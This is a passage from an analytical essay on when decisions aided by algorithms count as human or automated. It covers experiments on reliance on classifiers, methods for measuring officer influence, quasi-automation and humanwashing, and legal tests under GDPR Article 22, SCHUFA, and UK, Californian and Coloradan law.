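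### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for the item, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

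The first experiment had 60 participants. For half of them, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot, which made these participants poor inspectors. For the other half, the lengths overlapped less. Everyone worked with two systems, which classified 69% and 87% of items correctly. The second experiment gave 30 poor inspectors two accurate systems set to different priorities. One matched the students' own incentives, and the other hardly ever missed a defect but gave a red light for 65% of the good items.

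For each condition, the researchers calculated the share that a perfectly rational inspector would have, then applied the same formula to what the students did. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Inspector | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
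| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions put the conditions in nearly the right order, and the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, although that rests on only six averages. Both large errors involve inspectors who were poor at the task and had an accurate system that shared their priorities. They should have followed the light almost every time but relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, their extra influence made the results worse than if they had copied the light and ignored the rectangle.

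The last row confirms the less obvious prediction that a person has reason to rely less on a system that weighs errors differently than she does, even if it is much better than she is at telling good items from bad. Similarly, officers who care about wrongful refusals might do more of the deciding themselves if they know their benefit system is tuned to catch every ineligible applicant.

The students' self-ratings followed the measured shares closely, which suggests that an office could learn something by asking its officers how much they contribute. But Douer and Meyer found that the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Officers who misjudge the system may therefore also misjudge their own contribution.

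### When people may overrule and when they may only adjust

Another experiment shows how much the outcome depends on people's freedom to depart from the system's judgment. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 short statements from people describing their plans for the coming week, some true and some invented. They trained a classifier on most of the statements and used 325 of the others to test 586 human judges. Each judge gave ratings on a slider that ran from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive".

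One group started with the slider at the neutral midpoint and never saw the classifier's answer. Another group started with the slider at the classifier's answer and could move it anywhere. A third group also started there but could move it by only 10 points out of 100 in either direction.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | – |
| People without the classifier | 50% | 47% |
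| People who could overrule it | 51% | 47% |
| People who could only adjust it | 67% | 84% |

People who could overrule the classifier agreed with it no more often than people who had never seen its advice, so by this measure the advice had almost no net effect on the final verdicts. The judges had a large influence on the verdicts and made them less accurate, mostly by accepting deceptive statements as true. They recognised only 25% of the deceptive statements, while the classifier recognised 76%.

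In the third group, the rules stopped people from departing far from the classifier's output, so the 84% agreement is not a sign of deference. An office can also produce a high match rate by restricting what its officers may change.

Kleinberg and Verschuere also looked at the 180 statements that were hardest for the classifier, those with scores near the middle of its scale. An arrangement like variant C would refer such cases to a human. The classifier was right about 62% of them, unaided people 53%, and people who could overrule it 55%. The study used a word-counting classifier from 2020 and a task at which people do little better than chance, so it doesn't show that experienced officers would be no help with difficult benefit claims.

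*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment, found that human influence helped when child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. It observed their decisions with and without an algorithm's risk prediction, and calculated which children the algorithm alone would have chosen if it had picked the same number, highest risk first. Workers who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm would have produced alone. The workers and the algorithm chose different children, so the workers changed some outcomes. Comparing the whole pattern of decisions showed this better than an override count could.

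### Blind second assessments

Few benefit offices will run a full trial, but an office can still hide the recommendation from officers in a random sample of files and compare the match rate there with the rate in the other files. Alternatively, a second officer can decide a sample of finished files without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's answer.

The sample can be small if the effect is large. Suppose officers would match the recommendation in 82% of files when working blind. With 100 blind files, the observed rate will usually fall between 74% and 90%, clearly below 96%. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Wisconsin requires a much larger sample, since even 1,891 hearings left an uncertainty of a few points. Rating individual officers also requires more files, because 100 blind files split among ten officers leave only ten each.

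The main drawback of blind assessment is that it duplicates or slows work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants overseeing an AI system that graded tests mostly began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This amounts to a blind assessment of everything, which uses up the time the system was supposed to save. People also dislike the procedure. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which participants preferred designs that didn't make them decide before seeing the AI's advice.

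Some differences between the original outcome and the second officer's blind one may come from disagreement between officers rather than from the system's advice. Two officers might give different answers in 10% of files even without a system. The office can estimate this rate by having two officers decide the same few files without seeing the advice.

A blind assessment can show that the advice changed outcomes, but not why. In some of the 140 files the officer may have checked and endorsed the system's reasons, and in others she may have deferred to the system. The figure also goes out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool and later drifted back towards their old habits. An office that measured influence only in the first month could get a very different figure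 from one that waited two years.

### Planted errors

Another method is to plant some wrong recommendations in the queue and count how many the officers catch. This tests how they respond to the system's mistakes, which may be too rare in ordinary files to provide much evidence.

Beck and colleagues did this with the company reports. Participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a sentence giving one figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the sentences themselves, so they controlled every error. Four of the seven tables they used for scoring came with a wrong figure.

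The results depended heavily on the kind of error. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped or invented digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. If a benefit office planted only typing errors, its officers could pass the test easily and still miss most cases where the system misapplied the law.

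The test also has to include correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. One of the correct figures in the experiment looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

The results also depend on who does the checking. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it missed more errors. An office that tests a few volunteers may therefore learn little about the rest of its staff. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones.

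Planting errors is a lot of work because someone has to establish the right answer first, which took Beck and colleagues two rounds of expert checking. A benefit office also has to stop the wrongful refusals before the letters go out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on known-wrong cases, so an office could use the same files for both measurement and training.

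A missed error doesn't prove that the officer followed the system, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Everyone in the company-report experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many people would have misapplied the rules on their own. Measuring the influence of wrong advice also requires a blind group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study with this kind of comparison, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

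Planted errors also reveal little about how people check ordinary files. More than half of the scored tables contained one, so the participants had good reason to stay alert. An officer who has just confirmed fifty correct recommendations may no longer be alert. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that empirical research on human oversight consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

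### Review times and logs

Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, because the software can record them automatically. They are useful for identifying the worst cases. For example, an officer who confirms a refusal four seconds after opening a thirty-page file has not read it.

Longer times are much harder to interpret. Participants in the company-report experiment averaged 55 seconds per table whether or not they judged it correctly, and their total time on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. When Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other factors, slower participants were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Because the two analyses gave different results, an office would be unwise to set a minimum time and treat everything above it as a real review.

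Reviewers can also become faster and more accurate at the same time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt cases in which the court may rule against someone who never responded. With the tool, people spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. A supervisor who looked only at the times might have mistaken the reviewers' speed for inattention.

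However, people can become faster and more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

Logs can also record which documents an officer opened, in what order, and whether she changed a provisional answer after seeing the recommendation. If the claim depended on the tenancy agreement and she never opened it, she can't have checked it on that screen. But the log doesn't show whether she read a document she opened, and an officer who knows about the log can leave one open without reading it. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion. That pattern justifies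 a closer look, but an officer may accept a hundred recommendations in a row because all of them were right.

### From a batch to one applicant

These methods mostly describe batches of files, but an applicant wants to know about her own. Suppose she applied to the office where the advice changed 140 outcomes, and her outcome was one of the 960 that matched the recommendation. If nothing more is known about her file, the chance that the advice changed her outcome is about 15%. To estimate this more accurately, the office would need a record of what her officer thought before seeing the recommendation.

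Douer and Meyer describe a formula for single cases before rejecting it for their purposes. A person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make this person's action decisive. When the officer and the system both find against a claim and either finding would have been enough, changing one would make the other decisive. N is therefore 1 for both, and each has a responsibility of one half, which is sensible.

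The formula does worse in variant B, where the officer's signature is always decisive. N is therefore 0, and she gets the full score of 1 even if she signed without reading. The formula takes her action as given and ignores what led to it, the same mistake as looking only at the last step. Douer and Meyer have other objections, including that the formula covers only a known set of past actions and that people and machines usually perform interdependent tasks.

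Sometimes influence over a decision can't sensibly be divided into shares. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a disease so rare that neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis would justify treatment alone, but the two together could. If the doctor treats the patient on the combined evidence, removing either contribution would leave the patient untreated. Each contribution therefore has full counterfactual influence, and the two shares add up to 200%.

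## Rubber-stamping and the legal tests of human involvement

Most of the laws covered here apply one set of rules if a human was involved enough in a decision and another if she wasn't. None requires an organisation to calculate the human's and the AI system's shares of the decision. An organisation that wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of the process and spend as little as possible on her work.

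### Three cases of quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that would be completely automated except that they include humans as a rubber stamp. He discusses three cases.

The first is the partly self-driving car, which typically must have a human driver on board by law. Studies that Wagner cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they can do little about an emergency that develops faster. Drivers also can't easily predict the car's mistakes, which differ from their own because the car tends to misidentify objects, while people tend to lose concentration. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents.

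In border searches, police run software over social media data and passenger name records (the data that airlines hold on each booking) to estimate the probability that each passenger belongs to a group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they will search someone. In theory an officer can ignore a name that the software picks out, but people familiar with the practice told Wagner that this is very unlikely. One reason is that police use search results to adjust the software, so they want to know about its false alarms too. Another is that officers have little time. Frontex, the EU border agency, estimated that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Yet the officer, not the software's developers, is personally liable for a wrongful search.

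The officers' choice of a probability threshold is a policy, so it doesn't make any particular search a human decision. The decision to search is still quasi-automated. But if an officer opens a suitcase, finds nothing suspicious and lets the passenger go, she has made the decision to let the passenger go herself.

Wagner's last case is content moderation at Facebook as it worked when he was writing. Users complained about posts, and software chose which complaints to send to a human, partly by counting them and checking whether the media had covered the story. Low-paid contract workers then had a few seconds to judge each post, and more software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept these workers partly to give the impression of human agency.

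A moderator who looks at a photograph and removes it has judged it, even if this took only a few seconds, which can be enough to recognise a severed limb. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that checking that an image shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. A moderator with five seconds per post may decide the easy ones but only guess at those that depend on irony or local politics.

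### Wagner's criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- Time: the less time the human has for the task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
- Qualification: the same is true the less qualified she is.
- Liability: the more liability she carries for failures, the more likely it is that she is there to carry it.
- Support: psychological and other support for demanding work suggests that her role is real.
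- Adaptation: a process is more quasi-automated the more she has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her.
- Information: she needs access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
- Agency: she needs the authority to change the decision and should use it regularly.

Some of these criteria are better evidence than others. Time, qualification, information and authority affect whether she could have decided the case. Liability is at most a clue to why the organisation wanted her there, since surgeons carry a lot of liability and still make many decisions. Regular disagreement is a kind of override rate, and an officer with an accurate system may rarely have a reason to disagree. Wagner doesn't say how many criteria a process has to fail, or how badly, so the list is more useful for identifying suspicious processes than for settling close cases.

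His main complaint is that special legal rules for automated decisions often stop applying once a human takes part, even if she only rubber-stamps the result. He wants those rules to also cover quasi-automation. Employers would then gain nothing from adding a nominal reviewer, and he hopes some would give their reviewers more time and training instead.

### Humanwashing and agency laundering

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is about how people describe these processes. Just as greenwashing makes a product sound better for the environment than it is, humanwashing uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system as favorably as possible without disclosing its possible downsides.

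They object to the word "loop" in particular. In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machinery, and a human supervisor can be part of it. A benefit decision has no such return path, because the letter goes to the applicant and not back to the source of the data. In ordinary speech, being "in the loop" only means being informed, so an office can use the phrase for an officer who merely sees the outcomes. The public may then think that she controls them.

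Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, the claim of human involvement is likely to be humanwashing. An office could provide this evidence with the blind assessments described earlier. If it has never measured the human's effect, its claim is unsupported but may still be true.

Agency laundering is a way of avoiding questions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought explained fire. The chair has the power to do this alone but doesn't want to face the phlogiston scholars. So the chair appoints a committee of people who already want to abolish the subject, and then says that the committee decided. On their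 definition, someone launders their agency if they:

1. are morally responsible for some matter,
2. ensure that a process, person or entity has some causal responsibility for it,
3. ascribe morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that process, person or entity does,
4. thereby obscure how far they caused the result themselves, and
5. therefore fail to account adequately for outcomes that they are responsible for.

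The fifth condition excludes honest delegation. Suppose another chair also knows how a committee would vote but appoints one out of a commitment to democratic government in the department. This chair has to explain only the decision to appoint a committee, and can do so truthfully. The first chair wrongs the scholars even if abolishing the subject is a good idea, because the scholars can't demand the real reasons for abolishing it.

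Rubel and colleagues regard Facebook's advertising system as a clear real-world case. In 2017, ProPublica journalists found that advertisers could target users in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook replied that algorithms had generated the category from what users wrote in their profiles.

The manager of the benefit office could similarly try to cut spending by installing a system that she knows will recommend refusing most doubtful claims, then telling applicants that the software is objective. The definition also covers people, so she could instead launder her agency through the officers in variant B by telling applicants that a trained officer approved every refusal.

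Quasi-automation is a way of making decisions, humanwashing a way of describing them, and agency laundering a way to avoid explaining them. An office that admits its officers sign refusals unread has a quasi-automated process but isn't humanwashing. A vendor can humanwash a product in a brochure before anyone has bought it. The department chair launders agency without software, by using committee members who sincerely believe in what they vote for. Only quasi-automation is directly relevant to who made a decision, but the other two are good reasons not to rely on an organisation's own account of its decisions.

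### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers also add to the confusion. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human rarely specify what that person should do. The paper identifies nine roles a human can have, which can overlap.

| Role | Purpose of including a human |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counteract bias |
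| Resilience | To take over, or shut the system down, when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected |
| Accountability | To be liable or answerable |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users |

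Only the corrective role clearly requires the human to change outcomes in ordinary cases. Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent them questionnaires and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers probably prevented some errors, though they missed many others and the cases they reviewed may have differed in other ways. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

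In other roles, the human can do her job perfectly while the system makes the decisions. For example, a regulator could require a person to approve every trade by a high-frequency trading program, just to slow it down. She would do that even if she never rejected a trade. A human who only announces and explains decisions may make them more acceptable. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the human's explanations may have nothing to do with how the decision was made.

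An organisation can also give the accountability role to a powerless employee, who then absorbs legal and moral liability. Elish and Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues think a human might legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

### Conditions for a real review

Those four requirements are close to what any reviewer needs to do more than rubber-stamp. In a real review, the reviewer's own assessment of the case can change the outcome. She therefore needs the power to change it, the ability and evidence to tell whether she should, enough time, and no strong reason to keep quiet if she disagrees.

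**Authority.** In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even with expertise and ample time, its members could not have decided anyone's grade.

**Competence.** A reviewer has to understand both the subject and the system's output. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

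**Information.** Wagner quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a former EU advisory body of data protection authorities, which said that reviewers should consider all the available input and output data. A benefits officer who sees only a recommendation and a name has no data to check the recommendation against.

The reviewer has to finish checking a claim before the outcome takes effect, and how long she needs depends on the case. Two minutes may be enough for a claim with one payslip but not for a claim from a self-employed builder with three bank accounts.

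**Freedom from penalty.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. The rules allowed advisers to override the algorithm, but in some offices, managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or prohibited this. The advisers also had too much work and too little training, so several conditions were not met.

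The last condition is the least strict. An adviser who defies her manager has still made a decision. But an office with 1,000 files can't rely on staff to defy their managers, and staff may conform even without a threat. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

The EDPS paper also lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight, following work by Sterz and colleagues. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Employees could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. Good intentions are important for good oversight, but a decision should not need them to count as human, since an officer who refuses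 a claim out of prejudice still makes the decision herself. The targets matter to whether the Robodebt decisions were human because they discouraged staff from reviewing the notices carefully.

An officer can satisfy all five conditions and still click "confirm" without reading anything. The EDPS therefore suggests that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. It presents this as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

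### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The article doesn't define "solely". Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the example of rejecting an online credit application "without any human intervention".

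The Working Party's guidance requires human oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having someone press a button, although a literal reading of the article would allow it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, sent a lender negative information about a woman, OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected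 her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. As Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out, Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.
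2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit is the kind of decision that Article 22 covers. The dispute was about whether a score could itself be a decision.
3. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's probability of repaying a loan.
4. According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders draw strongly on the score, and a low one leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affects the applicant.
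5. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would fall into a gap. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic of the score, because it would not be the decision-maker, and the lender couldn't explain it, because it doesn't have the information.
6. A score is therefore an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

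The Court thus rejected SCHUFA's view, as the National Law Review puts it, that any harm comes from the independent decisions of whoever uses the score. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that individuals therefore don't have to invoke it. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Michalsons explains that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to consider whether German law provided an exception.

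The ruling makes it harder to use quasi-automation as a loophole. A bank can no longer be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal, because the relevant decision may have happened before she opened the file. The classification depends mainly on how strongly the score influences the lender's choice.

However, the Court gave no figure for "strongly". Evidence that low scores almost always lead to refusals is also only a match rate, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants the lenders would have refused without a score.

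Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the judgment broadly. They think a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide, provided the final decision was decisively based on the automated one. On this reading, an organisation can comply with the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

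The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence. Even if all these requirements are met, an officer could still follow every recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision.

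The ruling may not extend to variant B. The gap in protection arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. The benefit office does both, so it can't say that someone else has the information. A court could therefore limit the "draws strongly" test to scores from third parties. But a recommendation affects an applicant just as much when it comes from inside the office.

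### Whether the EU has amended Article 22

The EU had not amended Article 22 by June 2026. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part on 7 May. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this agreement changes the timetable for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, and describes the GDPR part as considerably more contested. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, includes Article 22. The campaign group Liberties lists automated welfare decisions among its concerns about the package.

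The Commission's version would replace the right "not to be subject to" these decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also let a solely automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If lawmakers adopted this version, organisations could lawfully automate more decisions. But it would keep the word "solely", so it would be as difficult as it is now to tell which decisions count as automated.

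### Tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" but lets ministers make regulations about what counts.

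The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, gives a better idea of what a reviewer should do. She should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. Having the power to disagree isn't enough by this standard.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that human involvement may not protect people if reviewers lack training, time or context. They also show that an organisation can distribute human involvement unfairly. Suppose a lender hides the system's prediction from its staff whenever the system is too uncertain. Systems tend to be less certain about groups they have little data on, so applicants from those groups would more often get an unaided human decision. They might wait longer, and the result would depend more on which loan officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues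 argue that UK discrimination law favours showing every prediction and putting a warning on the uncertain ones, although they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

California's test is more specific. In September 2025, the state approved regulations under its consumer privacy law covering technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

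The Californian rules cover competence, information and authority, and they require the reviewer to do the analysis as well as be able to do it. They don't mention time or penalties, but an officer with ten seconds per file could hardly do that analysis.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took another approach. As passed, it covers AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. This wording is useful for comparison because it avoids the question of whether a human was involved enough; the human's contribution does not affect whether an output meets the definition. In 2025 the state legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers debated revisions, so later amendments may apply to current cases.

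### Variant B under each test

Suppose three officers work under variant B, and each follows a recommendation to refuse a claim. The careful officer has plenty of time, works out from the payslips that the household earns too much, and changes a recommendation when she disagrees. The trusting officer also reads the file and understands the recommendation, but she almost always follows it, even when she disagrees, because she trusts the system more than herself. The clicking officer confirms every recommendation without reading anything.

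The table shows how the wording of each test applies to them, regardless of which organisations each law covers. The Californian rules, for example, cover businesses but not public benefit offices.

| Test | What it mainly depends on | Careful officer | Trusting officer | Clicking officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, taken literally | Labour: whether a human performs any step | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
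| Article 22 with the Working Party's guidance | Labour and communication: whether someone with authority, competence and the relevant data reviews the case | Not solely automated | Probably not solely automated | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA, if it extends to variant B | Influence: how strongly the outcome depends on the system's output | Probably not automated | Probably automated | Automated |
| UK Act of 2025 | Labour, and partly reasons: whether human involvement is meaningful | Not solely automated | Uncertain | Solely automated |
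| California | Labour and communication: whether the reviewer understands and analyses what she receives | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Influence: whether the system's output could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The tests disagree most about the trusting officer. She meets the Californian rules because she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with the rest of the file, and has the authority to change the result. The rules don't clearly require her to act on her own analysis. If she defers to the system and refuses a claim she would have granted, the decision is dominantly automated. SCHUFA's emphasis on influence fits that classification better than the Californian rules do.

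It is unclear whether the trusting officer would pass the UK test. She is certainly involved, and a tribunal might find her involvement meaningful because she reads every file. But if "meaningful" requires that her assessment can affect the decision, she fails the test in the cases where she sets her own assessment aside.

Applying SCHUFA could misclassify the careful officer's decisions. If the system is accurate, she may work out each answer herself and still agree with it in 96% of cases. A court that inferred strong reliance from that rate of agreement would treat her like the clicking officer.

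Colorado's 2024 text covers all three officers' decisions but doesn't determine who made them. It covers the careful officer's refusal because the recommendation could have changed it. It is much easier to show that a recommendation could have changed a decision than to show whether it did, and this test also removes the incentive to add a human who is involved in name only. The disadvantage is that an office gets no credit under this definition for giving its officers time to read the files.

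None of the tests explicitly depends on whether the officer formed a view before she saw the recommendation. This omission is strange because outsiders find it so hard to prove that a human decided. A record of her provisional answer would help show whether she considered the case carefully or just trusted the recommendation.

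## Settling a particular case when the criteria disagree

The legal tests classify the trusting officer's decision differently, partly because they rest on different criteria. To classify a decision like hers, we need to know which criterion should take priority when they conflict. We start with two cases where the conflict is sharper.

### A clerk with a score and a judge with a draft

A clerk in another benefit office interviews an applicant for an hour. She phones the landlord, asks for two missing bank statements, decides that the applicant is telling the truth about separating from her husband, and enters all this into a form. Software turns the entries into a score. The office's rules require the clerk to refuse anyone who scores above 70, and the applicant scores 74. The clerk thinks the applicant should get the benefit, but she has no power to override the score and signs the refusal.

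In the second case, a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant. An AI system finds the relevant law, summarises the evidence and drafts a complete judgment in the landlord's favour. The judge reads the draft before she has formed a view. She then reads the lease and the witness statements, and considers the tenant's best argument, that the landlord had agreed to wait for the rent. She rejects it because the tenant's own messages show that he knew the deadline had passed, a point the draft doesn't rely on. She gives the parties this reason in court and signs the draft without changing a word.

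| Criterion | The clerk's refusal | The judge's eviction order |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Mainly human | Mainly automated |
| Communication | Mainly automated | Unclear |
| Justificatory links | Automated | Human |

The clerk performs most of the steps, and some involve discretion. Another clerk might not have believed the applicant, which would have changed the score. But she talks mostly with other people. The system gives her a result she can't respond to, and the refusal goes against her own reasons.

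The judge performed few of the steps, and the system had a lot of discretion in choosing which precedents to include, but the reasons for the eviction were hers. It is unclear how the communication criterion applies, because the draft came first and she sent back only her signature, although she could have rewritten or rejected it.

Most people would probably say that the system refused the applicant and that the judge evicted the tenant. A rule for combining the criteria should either match these judgments or come with an explanation of why they are wrong.

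### Requiring all three to point to the human

The strictest rule counts a decision as human only if it qualifies as human on all three criteria. This rule is hard to cheat, because an office that gives its clerk more typing, or adds a comment box that nobody uses, would still fail the criterion about reasons. If a wrong label could deprive an applicant of a human review, it also seems sensible to err towards "automated", as this rule does.

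The rule works well for the clerk's case, but under it the judge's order was not a human decision. This is hard to accept, because judges have long signed judgments that human clerks researched and drafted, and nobody concludes that the clerks decided those cases. Under this rule, a person who gets enough help with the preparatory work no longer counts as having made the decision, however carefully she thinks about the result.

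A defender of the rule could reply that failing it doesn't make a decision automated, only that decisions meeting all three criteria are safely human and the others need a closer look. A regulator could usefully sort a thousand files this way, but the judge's order would still need a closer look.

### Adding up scores

Because each criterion comes in degrees, an office can score a decision on each one and add up the scores. Unlike a strict rule, a total lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and anyone can see how the office reached its answer.

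Suppose scores run from 0 (entirely the system's) to 10 (entirely the human's), and a total above 5 makes a decision dominantly human. The scores below are invented but fit the two cases. In the last column, labour gets 60% of the weight and the other two criteria get 20% each.

| | Labour | Communication | Reasons | Total, equal weights | Total, labour at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
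| Judge | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Changing the weights reverses both verdicts, and we cannot tell from the cases which weights are right. The clerk could also raise her total by interviewing for longer, even though the score would still determine the result.

If we choose weights to fit the cases everyone agrees about, the score for reasons can come very close to deciding the classification by itself. Suppose everyone agrees that a decision with 0 for reasons is never human, even with full marks on the other two criteria. Reasons then need at least half of the total weight, so full marks for reasons are enough to reach 5 even when the other two scores are 0.

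### Giving justification priority

On the third rule, the reasons that settled the outcome determine the classification. The argument for it builds on the one about deference:

1. If someone or something settles a question by weighing considerations, whoever or whatever did the weighing that settled it mainly made the decision.
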